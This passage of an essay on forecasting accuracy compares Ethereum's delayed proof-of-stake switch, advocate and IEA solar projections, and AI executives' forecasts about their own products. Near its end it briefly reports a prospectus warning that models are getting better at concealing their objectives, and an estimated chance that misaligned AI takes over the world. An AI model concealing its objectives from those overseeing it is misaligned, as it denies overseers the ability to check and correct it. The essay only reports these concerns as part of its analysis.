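| Buterin | By January 2017 | Late 2017 | About 4 years 9 months | – |
| Lubin | March 2018 | By March 2019 | 3 years 6 months | 350% |
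| Hancock | May 2021 | Before December 2021 | 9.5 months | 140% |
| Beiko and colleagues | October 2021 | Before June 2022 | 3.5 months | 44% |
| Buterin | May 2022 | August 2022 if nothing went wrong | 2 weeks | 14% |
| Core developers | June 2022 | Mid-September 2022 | On time | 0% |
| Core developers | August 2022 | September 15 or 16, 2022 | On time | 0% |

Much of the steady decline in overruns would have happened even if forecasters had learned nothing. Tual in 2015 and Lubin in 2018 both thought the switch was a year away. Someone who always answered "one year" would also have had a 615% overrun in July 2015, and would have been exactly right in September 2021.

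In 2021 the developers' forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of "one year". In May, Hancock aimed for a switch in seven months, but it was 16 months away. In October, Beiko and colleagues aimed for eight months, and it was 11 months away. The forecasts became clearly better than "one year" only in May 2022, when the developers had set a date for switching Ropsten, one of their main test networks. Locke (2022), in *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin says the blockchain's highly anticipated 'merge' will happen*, also quoted Buterin as warning of possible delays to September or October, a range that included the actual date.

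The 2021 dates may not have been anyone's best guess, because developers might deliberately set a tight deadline for the bomb to keep up the pressure. Beiko and colleagues noted that the bomb "can be delayed further". But a more realistic Ethereum Improvement Proposal, *EIP-3238* from January 2021, would have set the offset at 11,000,000, only about two months short of the offset that finally proved sufficient. The developers chose 9,700,000 and had to postpone the bomb twice more.

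Some statements were too vague to score. At a conference in Prague in autumn 2018, almost four years before the switch, Buterin said that proof of stake was "really no longer so far away" (Golstein 2018, *Buterin*).

### The reasons developers gave

The developers had promised a date before they had a working design. In the simplest kind of proof of stake, a validator can approve two conflicting versions of the record without penalty, so the network may never agree on which is right. CoinDesk calls this the "nothing-at-stake" problem. Ethereum's design, Casper, used deposits to punish validators who did this, but the details took years to settle. Buterin (2016) explained in *Ethereum Research Update* that the team abandoned its second prototype, released in early 2016, because validators had to send far too many messages. A later plan, described in CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Big Switch*, was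 to secure one block in a hundred with proof of stake and leave the rest to miners, but the whole network eventually switched at once.

Emergencies also took up time. Copeland mentions the hack of the DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and attacks that flooded the network with traffic. The attacks in the autumn of 2016 alone took two hard forks to fix.

In May 2021 Buterin told an audience in Hong Kong that the project's biggest problems had been with people and that there had been "a lot of internal team conflicts". Fortune (2021) attributed the delay to the complexity of proof of stake. According to DL News' *Vitalik Buterin reveals five ways he'd rebuild Ethereum from scratch*, Buterin gave another reason in 2024, saying that the developers had wasted effort trying to make proof of stake perfect and should have accepted "a somewhat crappier version" earlier. He thought a much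 simpler version would have been possible in 2018.

If he is right, part of the delay came from developers raising their standards after making the forecast. But they also dropped something they had promised. By 2018 the plan for Serenity included sharding, which would divide the network's work among groups of computers so that it could handle more transactions. The 2022 switch did not include sharding, so the Serenity forecasts, read strictly, missed by even more than the table shows.

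### Planning fallacy or promotion?

The planning fallacy fits the delay well, since the developers were forecasting their own project and had already been late with an earlier part of it. Buterin told the Hong Kong audience that he had expected to build the original blockchain in three months and it took 18. He had then expected proof of stake to take one year and said it had taken six, but the switch was still 16 months away. He added that people who haven't done a project themselves may not believe how late complex work usually runs, but the developers who set the 2021 targets had that experience and still set them too early.

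A better test would be whether the same developers gave realistic dates for other people's projects, but there is no record of that. Miners stood to lose from the switch, and in October 2016 one of them, replying to the thread that cepni (2016) opened as *PoS Date*, wrote that some people expected proof of stake in early 2017 and others in late 2017. If miners gave the same early dates as developers, hope alone cannot explain those dates. But this is one anonymous comment, and the miners may have been repeating what the developers said.

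The developers also had a financial reason to give early dates. In January 2016 the Ethereum Foundation, which paid for much of the development, held about 2.25 million ether, 500 bitcoins and only $100,000 in ordinary money. Buterin (2016) estimated in *Ethereum Foundation Internal Update* that this would last about a year if the price of ether did not change. The foundation was selling ether every day to pay its bills, so anything that raised the price, including an early date for the switch, would have helped it survive.

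The developers' publications only partly fit this motive. When Buterin released the first Serenity prototype in *Understanding Serenity, Part I* (2015), he called it suitable only for testing and gave no launch date. A year later he openly described the abandoned design, again without giving a date. Someone mainly trying to raise the price would probably have been less candid, although Buterin also wrote that the research would "start to bear fruit very soon".

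Forecasts may also have varied with the audience. Lubin, whose company ConsenSys built software for Ethereum, gave his one-year forecast at a conference. CryptoSlate reported that opinion at a developers' meeting the following month seemed to range from six months to several years. The difference is consistent with Lubin's forecast being promotional, but he may also have been more optimistic than the people at the meeting.

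The technical proposals are harder to explain as promotion. If a bomb date was too early, the developers themselves had to organise another upgrade, and the repeated delays embarrassed them. In June 2022 they debated whether another postponement would look bad. Fortune (2022) reports that one of them, Andrew Ashikhmin, told the others that postponing sent "a good signal that we're doing the responsible thing". They chose the later date, and this time it was accurate.

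Honest error probably explains more of the 2015 forecast than of the later ones. Buterin recalled in a 2020 interview with Unchained that proof of stake had started from "being not sure if they can even work". Nobody could have estimated the remaining work well at that stage. Tual added that the network would adopt proof of stake "if it proves itself", but he expressed no such doubt about the date. By 2021 the developers had six years of experience with the project, and their targets were still too early.

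### Wrong about the date, right about the outcome

The switch worked. Locke describes developers watching the new system start to confirm transactions at about 3 a.m. Eastern time on September 15, which surprised doubters who had pointed to the many delays. Like Simon in his forecast about chess, the developers correctly predicted that the event would happen but were wrong by years about when.

A forecast such as "proof of stake by July 2016" combines two claims:

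P(switch by a date) = P(switch ever happens) × P(switch by that date, if it ever happens)

A missed deadline is evidence against both the claim that Ethereum would switch to proof of stake and the claim that it would do so soon. The more confident someone was that any switch would come soon, the more the delay should lower their confidence that it will come at all. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave the switch an 80% chance of ever happening and, if it did happen, a 90% chance of happening within a year. After a year without it, they should lower the 80% to 29%. If their second estimate had been 10% instead of 90%, they should lower the 80% only to 78%.

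If Ethereum's developers had been sure of their early dates, the delays should have greatly reduced their confidence that the switch would ever happen. They kept working on it, so they probably either were less sure of the dates than they sounded or saw enough progress to make up for the delays. Doubters who took the dates literally had some reason to give up on the project after 2016, but much less by September 2022. By then, the proof-of-stake chain had been running alongside the old one since December 2020, and the developers had already switched the Ropsten test network.

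Ethereum is an unusually favourable example, however. People still discuss its delays partly because the project succeeded, while many projects that slipped for years and then failed have been forgotten. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how often long-delayed technologies eventually arrive.

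## Solar power forecasts by advocates and by the International Energy Agency

A list of famous failed forecasts cannot show how often enthusiasts are wrong, because it leaves out how many forecasts they made in total. Most of the enthusiasts in the earlier cases also worked in or around computing and may share habits that people in other fields do not. Solar power is a useful check because its advocates published numerical projections for years alongside those of the International Energy Agency, a respected official body, and the advocates' projections were more accurate. This case was chosen because the enthusiasts did well, so it can't supply a failure rate either, but it does show that automatically discounting enthusiasts' projections can make a forecast less accurate.

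The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments, mostly of wealthy countries, and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The advocates are the campaign group Greenpeace and its partners, including the European Photovoltaic Industry Association (EPIA), whose members sold solar panels. The advocates had motives for both desirability bias and promotion, and they openly wanted to change the outcome. *Solar Generation IV* (2007), by EPIA and Greenpeace, said that the world should "by all means" avoid the future in the IEA's reference scenario, and asked readers to prove that scenario wrong.

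### Projected and actual capacity

In *Solar Generation* (2001), EPIA and Greenpeace made the advocates' first projection, 207 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels by 2020. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though panels reach full power only in strong sun. Teske, Schäfer and colleagues (2008), in *Energy [R]evolution*, a report for Greenpeace and the European Renewable Energy Council, raised the figure to 269 GW. Teske, Zervos and colleagues (2010), in *Energy [R]evolution*, projected 335 GW, or 439 GW in an "advanced" version that assumed faster growth in renewables and earlier closure of coal plants.

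The IEA published several scenarios with different assumptions about government policy. In *Energy Technology Perspectives* (2008), its baseline had 30 GW of solar panels by 2020, while its Blue Map scenario, in which the world halves its emissions by 2050, had 130 GW. The reference scenario in its 2009 outlook, which Greenpeace used as a baseline, had about 80 GW. A 2010 roadmap, which set out what solar power could achieve with strong support, had 210 GW.

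Our World in Data's *Total solar capacity* (2026) charts official figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which put capacity at roughly 700 GW at the end of 2020.

| Projection | Solar panels in 2020 | Actual capacity was higher by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| IEA baseline (2008) | 30 GW | 23 |
| IEA reference scenario (2009) | 80 GW | 9 |
| IEA Blue Map (2008) | 130 GW | 5.4 |
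| EPIA and Greenpeace (2001) | 207 GW | 3.4 |
| IEA roadmap (2010) | 210 GW | 3.3 |
| Teske and colleagues (2008) | 269 GW | 2.6 |
| Teske and colleagues (2010), basic | 335 GW | 2.1 |
| Teske and colleagues (2010), advanced | 439 GW | 1.6 |

All the projections were too low, including those by people who sold solar panels. The advocates' projection from 2001 was about as accurate as the IEA's most optimistic one from 2010.

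The IEA's errors look just as large when measured in time. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics to again highlight IEA’s unrealistic renewable* (2015) reports that the IEA's 2010 outlook projected 180 GW of solar by 2024, and that the world reached that level in January 2015. The IEA had allowed 14 years and it took just over four, an overrun of about −70%, compared with +300% for Simon's chess forecast. pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* reported at the time that the IEA's main scenario in 2012 had just over 600 GW by 2035. The world passed that around 2020.

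The projections for 2030 in the 2008 and 2010 editions of *Energy [R]evolution* have also turned out too low. The highest was 1,330 GW, in the advanced version of 2010. IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) puts solar capacity at 2,397 GW at the end of 2025, already 80% higher. Jäger-Waldau (2026) gives 2,953 GW for the same date, probably in part because he counts the panels' peak output, whereas IRENA counts the maximum power that plants can deliver.

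### How energy models missed the fall in costs

Most forecasters expected solar power to stay expensive. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections from energy-economy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, annual falls of 2.6%, 6% and 15% compound to total falls of 23%, 46% and 80%.

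These cost errors are closely connected to the errors about capacity. Solar panels, like many manufactured goods, have become cheaper by a fairly constant percentage each time the total ever produced has doubled. Economists call this Wright's law. Using installed capacity as a rough measure of production, we can write it as

cost = starting cost × (capacity / starting capacity)^(−b)

where b sets how quickly costs fall. For solar panels the historical figure is roughly 20% per doubling, which makes b about 0.32. The world had about 40 GW in 2010. A modeller who expected 80 GW by 2020 would have expected one doubling and a 20% fall in cost, close to the average projection that Way and colleagues found. With 700 GW, there were about four doublings, and the formula gives a fall of 60%.

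A forecaster can make a low projection look reasonable through circular reasoning, by assuming that costs will hardly fall because few people will buy panels, then using those high costs to justify the low sales. A forecaster can do this without wanting solar power to fail. Costs actually fell by 80%, so even someone who used Wright's law and guessed the capacity correctly would have predicted too small a fall.

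Way and colleagues tested their own forecasting methods on past data for more than 50 technologies and concluded that such methods are more reliable than most energy models. Their test may somewhat overstate the reliability of extrapolation, because technologies with long price records are mostly those that sold well enough to stay on the market.

Forecasters have continued to miss falls in cost. pv magazine describes a comparison of 150 scenarios from 40 studies, in which a few studies tracked the decline in solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the steep drop that followed. Commercial analysts have also underestimated how much solar would be installed. Since 2011, first-quarter forecasts from BloombergNEF, which sells energy forecasts to investors, have averaged about 10% below the amount actually installed.

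### Were these forecasts at all?

The IEA's main defence is that its scenarios describe what would happen under a given set of policies and do not predict which policies governments will adopt. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, made this case in November 2015 when a journalist asked him about the low solar figures. According to pv magazine, he said that the IEA bases its projections on the government support in place when it makes them, and that "If the policies change, the numbers do change". He added that its solar numbers in the scenario with strong climate policy had been "on the dot", as had its projections for hydropower and wind, and that solar supplied only 0.1% of the world's energy.

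The distinction is fair. If a doctor says a patient will get worse without treatment, and the patient takes the treatment and recovers, the doctor was not wrong. The distinction also applies to the advocates. The German Aerospace Center, which did the modelling for the Greenpeace reports, calls the 2015 edition (Rutovitz, Dominish and colleagues (2015), in *Energy [R]evolution*) a "normative" scenario, meaning one that starts from a goal and works out how to reach it. Greenpeace was less careful with the distinction once solar power had boomed. Greenpeace's *The Energy [R]evolution 2015* (2015) refers to the organization's past scenarios as "our predictions". If solar power had failed, Greenpeace could have blamed a lack of political will.

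A fair comparison needs scenarios with similar policies. The closest pair dates from 2008, when the IEA's Blue Map and Teske and colleagues' scenario for Greenpeace both had global emissions falling by about half by 2050. The IEA's scenario had 130 GW of solar panels by 2020, and Greenpeace's had 269 GW. The IEA's baseline was 30 GW, so the policy assumption accounts for a factor of about four in the ninefold gap between that baseline and Greenpeace's figure, leaving a factor of about two. Not all of this remainder is due to a better view of solar power, because Teske and colleagues had ruled out nuclear power and carbon capture (trapping the carbon dioxide from power plants and storing it underground) and so needed more renewable energy to reach the same goal.

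Birol's claim about the climate scenario fits the 2010 edition poorly. In IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* (2010), the scenario with the strongest climate policy assumed a Chinese target of 20 GW of solar power by 2020, but China had about 250 GW that year. It also projected 16 GW for Brazil in 2035, a level Brazil had far exceeded by 2024, when it passed 50 GW. Birol did not name an edition and may have had a later one in mind. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), an article on a study of the outlooks since 1993, reports that even their most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth.

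The policy defence also does not easily explain why the IEA's projections kept coming out too low. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, discusses a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the panels already installed, then projected that annual installations would stay about the same from then on. Several European governments cut their solar subsidies in those years, so the policy surprises did not all favour solar. If policy changes were the whole explanation, some of the IEA's projections should have been too high.

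Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) reports that outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW in 2015, when it added 50 GW. This range may understate the 2010 outlook's forecast a little, since 180 GW by 2024 implies an average of about 10 GW a year. Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, and pv magazine covers the solar industry, so many of the IEA's critics have an interest too. However, the capacity figures they use are public, and the error is far too large to be explained by differences in how people count capacity.

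Policy depends partly on cost. The Chinese government raised its solar targets several times as panels became cheaper. A forecaster who holds policy fixed therefore leaves out one of the main effects of falling prices, and will underestimate the growth of any technology whose costs are falling quickly.

The conditions in the Greenpeace scenario were not fully met either. Teske and colleagues wrote in 2008 that most of the world would have to stop building coal power stations by 2015, and they assumed that rich countries would charge for carbon emissions from 2010. Solar capacity was still 2.6 times what they projected. Solar power received generous support of its own, especially in Germany and China, but the advocates underestimated how much it could grow without the wider changes they were campaigning for.

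### Extrapolation, luck and the other technologies

Advocates seem to have forecast solar growth more accurately mostly because they were willing to extrapolate. Teske and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the world could achieve their advanced scenario if renewables kept growing by 25% to 35% a year, as they had over the previous decade. Solar capacity then grew by 33% a year, from about 40 GW in 2010 to 700 GW in 2020. Teske and colleagues took their growth rates from the renewables industry, which had an obvious interest in high ones.

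Experts at official bodies may find it harder than advocates to publish forecasts of steep cost declines. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* quotes the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir, who said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years. Fear of looking foolish can bias a forecast as much as hope can, and something similar may have affected the neutral forecasters who underestimated AI. Gambhir also warned that solar prices could hit a floor.

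The advocates did badly at distinguishing solar panels from technologies that would not succeed, which suggests they did not understand why solar panels in particular would. The table compares their projections for 2020 with IRENA's figures for the end of 2025, which gives each technology five extra years to reach the projected level.

| Technology | Projected for 2020, 2008 edition | Projected for 2020, 2010 edition | Actual, end of 2025 |
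|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 893 GW | 878 to 1,140 GW | 1,291 GW |
| Bioenergy | 233 GW | 212 to 214 GW | 155 GW |
| Geothermal | 46 GW | 49 to 69 GW | 15.6 GW |
| Wave and tidal | 17 GW | 29 to 58 GW | 0.5 GW |

Wind power reached the 2008 edition's figure about two years late. Geothermal power was still at a third of its figure, and wave and tidal power at about 3% of theirs. The advocates also greatly overestimated another kind of solar power, which uses mirrors to concentrate sunlight and make steam. The 2008 edition projected 83 GW for 2020 and the 2010 edition projected 105 to 225 GW, but the actual world total was less than 10 GW.

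In 2008 they projected 2,719 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds by 2020, and the actual total was about 2,800 GW. The projection was close because they underestimated solar panels by hundreds of gigawatts and overestimated almost everything else, though an advocate could still cite the total as a success.

Greenpeace's opposition to nuclear power and carbon capture is harder to judge as a forecast, because Teske and colleagues left both out on the grounds that they considered them unsafe or undesirable. Their scenario did have the world phasing out nuclear power, which has not happened. Global output is about what it was in 2008, and Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, report that the IEA expects it to rise 39% by 2035 under governments' stated policies. The advocates look better on carbon capture, which very few power stations use. Sven Teske, the lead author of the Greenpeace scenarios,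 found in *IEA World Energy Outlook* that the IEA had overestimated carbon capture, nuclear power and fossil fuels. He was judging a rival's record, but the IEA does seem to have expected too much of carbon capture so far.

The advocates were hopeful about every renewable technology and cool towards its competitors, and it was partly luck that solar did so well. They extrapolated growth for all renewables, and solar panels happened to suit that method because factories can mass-produce them and improve them quickly. Geothermal wells and tidal plants are mostly large projects that engineers must fit to each site, which leaves less room for costs to fall in the same way.

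The IEA's pattern of error would also fit a bias towards established forms of energy. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, a body critical of the IEA, accused the agency in 2015 of "holding back the global energy transition for years". But according to pv magazine, the study of past outlooks found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Assuming that the future will resemble the present would also produce the same errors without any motive. Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?* reports that the United States pressed the agency to play down renewables in 2025, but that was too late to explain the outlooks of 2008 to 2015.

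The IEA's recent projections are again nearly flat. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency expected almost 600 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, just over 500 GW in 2026 and around 540 GW a year by 2035. The agency's record is a good reason to suspect these projections are too low. But extrapolating past growth is no longer a safe alternative. If solar capacity kept growing by 33% a year, it would reach about 42,000 GW by 2035 and could generate more than twice as much electricity as the world uses today.

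## AI company leaders' forecasts of their own products

Unlike solar power's advocates, who were mostly forecasting what other people would build, the leaders of AI companies are forecasting what their own staff will build. They see new models months before the public does, which should make their forecasts more accurate, but they also need investors to believe in those models. By November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company with commitments that large has an obvious reason to say that powerful AI is close.

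### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

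Amodei was more confident that AI would write 90% of code than that it would write all of it, which he said only "may" happen. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted him correctly, but a photo caption in the article described him as predicting that AI would write all code within a year. Other executives gave much lower figures. Arvind Krishna of IBM expected AI to write 20% to 30% of code, and Sundar Pichai of Google said it already wrote more than 25% of his company's new code.

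Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The most natural reading is that he meant all professional software. It would be more favorable to his forecast to assume he meant only Anthropic's code, since its engineers get new versions of Claude first and have strong reasons to use them.

In October 2025, seven months after his forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and added "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first half of his answer. A month earlier, he had put the share at "70, 80, 90%".

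In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked the claim against Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It concluded that the forecast had not come true, even on the generous reading. The answer depended heavily on whether "code" meant only what engineers merge into the shared code base or also included the many scripts they run once and throw away.

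| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in October 2025, as Redwood Research estimated it |
|---|---|
| Code merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams | Around 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |
| All code merged at Anthropic | About 50% |
| All professional software | No figure, but the forecast looks "substantially worse" |

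Even if AI had written 90% of code, that would have meant less than it seems to. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand and then has an AI write another 900. The AI's share is now 90%, but she still writes as much by hand as before, and the extra lines may not be worth much. Researchers have tried to measure directly how much faster engineers work with AI.

Redwood Research made its estimate from outside Anthropic, but figures that Anthropic later published support it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If the share rose steadily between those dates, it was about 45% in October 2025. The rise could have been uneven, but the share seems unlikely to have been 90% in October and then lower in May, after seven months of better models.

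Anthropic probably reached 90% at some point in the following months. The French trade publication LeMagIT put that figure in the headline of its report on Anthropic's share prospectus, published in late October 2026 (*90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). If both figures measure the same thing, Amodei's forecast came true for Anthropic 14 to 19 months after he made it, which is 130% to 220% longer than his outer limit of six months. Redwood Research had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, so its estimate may have been slightly too short as well.

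Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research took him to mean about a 65% chance within six months. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%. His claim that the forecast had come true is more troubling than one bad score, because he runs the company and could have checked the actual figure. Kurzweil also graded his own forecasts more generously than outsiders did, but he was interpreting vague statements about the whole world.

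Redwood Research was likewise worried less by Amodei's forecast than by his failure to admit it was wrong. It advised readers not to rely on his casual remarks, even about simple facts, but said it still believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. In the same analysis, Redwood estimated a 20% chance that misaligned AI will take over the world within ten years, so it is not a critic that dismisses AI.

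### Were leaders only slightly early?

Amodei's forecast fits a rule proposed by Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little progress. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. He wrote that a listener who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's 14 to 19 months falls at the late end of that range.

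Other leaders have made forecasts that are specific enough to check at least roughly. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's company xAI makes the model Grok. Most of the forecasts below come from two collections, *2025 in AI predictions* and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
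|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Graded as missed, but debatable |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI will probably arrive before January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI in 5 to 10 years | Open |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AI able to invent deep scientific hypotheses in 3 to 5 years | Open |
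| Musk | 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026, "for sure" | Open until December 31, but very unlikely |
| OpenAI | 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Right about 2026, too cautious about 2028 |
| Musk | November 10, 2026 | Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two to three months | Open until February 10, 2027 |

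OpenAI's forecast is the clearest case of a company underestimating its own technology. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, well beyond the very small discoveries OpenAI had forecast. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was more accurate when he said in July 2025 that AI systems would probably become world-class mathematicians within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

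Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and then checks whether a model can do it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks on this measure by about March 2026, and that a later model managed at least 16 hours. However, METR's usual measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. At an 80% success rate, the best models had reached about three hours in April, so Schrittwieser's forecast came true only by the 50% standard.

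Altman's forecast about agents is hard to grade. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss, but Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and some software engineers were handing whole tasks to agents by the end of 2025. Hassabis set himself a clearer test. He asked for an AI that could come up with a new conjecture comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and said that proving existing conjectures would not be enough. Recent results in mathematics are impressive but don't yet meet that standard.

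In 2025, Musk still thought that AI smarter than any human might arrive that year, but he moved his latest possible date back a year, to 2026. His most recent forecast is narrower and easier to check. According to International Business Times UK, he conceded that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Even if it does, Grok 5 could still trail a newer Anthropic model by then. The result may also depend on the test used, since one model can be better at coding and another at mathematics.

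Neither AI Forecast Ledger nor *2025 in AI predictions* shows how often leaders are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions", and only five of its twelve had been judged by August 2026. The only one judged correct came from someone outside the companies. *2025 in AI predictions* is a convenience sample, and it notes that people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

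Todd's rule has a similar weakness. He scored 18 months of progress, so a six-month forecast that really needed two years would appear not to have come true yet, and could not push his upper limit past 18 months. The rule also rests on a period when AI was improving unusually fast. Todd has some stake in the answer too, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of buying into the hype of AI chief executives. He was open about his own errors, though, most of which were underestimates.

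The rule is much less informative for long forecasts than for short ones. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, but stretching Altman's four-year forecast of AGI by up to the same factor could move the deadline from January 2029 to as late as January 2037. Nobody has yet been able to check whether leaders' long forecasts slip by the same proportion.

### Belief or promotion

Critics often read leaders' forecasts as marketing, because short timelines help companies raise money and attract staff. The record in the table only partly supports this. A company trying only to sound impressive would not have predicted "very small discoveries" for a year in which its models solved major problems. Amodei and Musk both made forecasts that were too early, as the critics would expect, but leaders could be early for reasons other than promotion.

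Selection is one of those reasons. Fortune (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who helped score Kurzweil's forecasts, as saying that people who are very optimistic about current methods are "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies" developing them. The planning fallacy could also explain Amodei's error, since he was forecasting his own company's work. A leader could be sincere under any of these explanations. The way to test whether leaders are instead promoting their products is to check whether their forecasts change in private or under legal liability.

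Some private forecasts became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. In July 2017 another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk that within three years robotics should be completely solved, and AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by 2020. If leaders exaggerated only in public, their private forecasts would have been more cautious, and this one was not. But Musk was then OpenAI's most important donor and the email was part of a discussion about funding, so Sutskever also had something to gain from sounding optimistic. The email also doesn't show what Altman or Amodei privately expected in 2025.

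Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because American law makes it much easier to sue over a false statement in a prospectus than over a chief executive's optimistic remark in an interview. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, 2026, shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. People who buy shares in such an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

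Anthropic's wording on code became more careful. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the risk section of the prospectus, where the company says that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A year earlier, Amodei had told Benioff that the 90% figure was absolutely true. The interview was the less reliable source, though the contrast is weaker if LeMagIT's 90% also comes from the prospectus, as its headline suggests. In that case the company gave investors the number under legal liability, but only once it was probably accurate.

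Anthropic has told the American government, investors and the public much the same thing about the prospect of far more capable AI. Its March 2025 submission to the government, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, repeated Amodei's public view that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline has not passed. The company defined powerful AI as AI that, among other abilities, matches or exceeds Nobel prize winners in most disciplines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as putting "closing the loop" at the core of the business plan, which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human help. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. In *When AI builds itself*, written for the public, it said that AI capable of building its own successor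 was not inevitable but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

This consistency is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about where AI is heading. It is weaker evidence that they believe their predicted dates, because a business plan can depend on an event without specifying the year. A company that wanted both investment and favourable policy would also have reason to tell everyone the same story.

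Anthropic's spending also suggests that its leaders' forecasts are sincere. Rijo reports that the company's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its commitments for computing power equal about 13 years of revenue. Executives who privately expected slow progress would be taking an enormous risk by signing such contracts. But much of the money comes from investors, and the contracts could still pay off if demand for ordinary AI products keeps growing, even if AGI arrives decades late.

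The evidence suggests Amodei sincerely expects powerful AI soon and sometimes describes his company's progress too favourably. Musk's record is harder to interpret because his predictions about both Tesla's cars and AI have been too early, and either a sincere optimist or a promoter could have made those errors.

### Forecasts of harm

Leaders of AI companies also predict that their products could do terrible damage, which is unusual for sellers. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make it less able to measure whether they are aligned.

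These warnings may be honest. Desirability bias should lead people to underestimate the harm their own work might do, so a leader who publicly gives a 10% to 25% chance of disaster seems to be resisting that bias. Some of the concern also predates the products. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that, after wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, he had decided that almost certainly no one could.

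Anthropic has also lost business over its stated worries. As Nolan describes, it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose business for its principles, though the dispute was about how people use AI and had little to do with extinction.

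Warnings can also be read as advertising. A model that might end civilisation must be very powerful, so anyone who forecasts catastrophe is also forecasting that the product will work. Altman's 2015 email can be read this way too, because he suggested that someone other than Google should build AI first, and the warning was part of his case for starting a new project.

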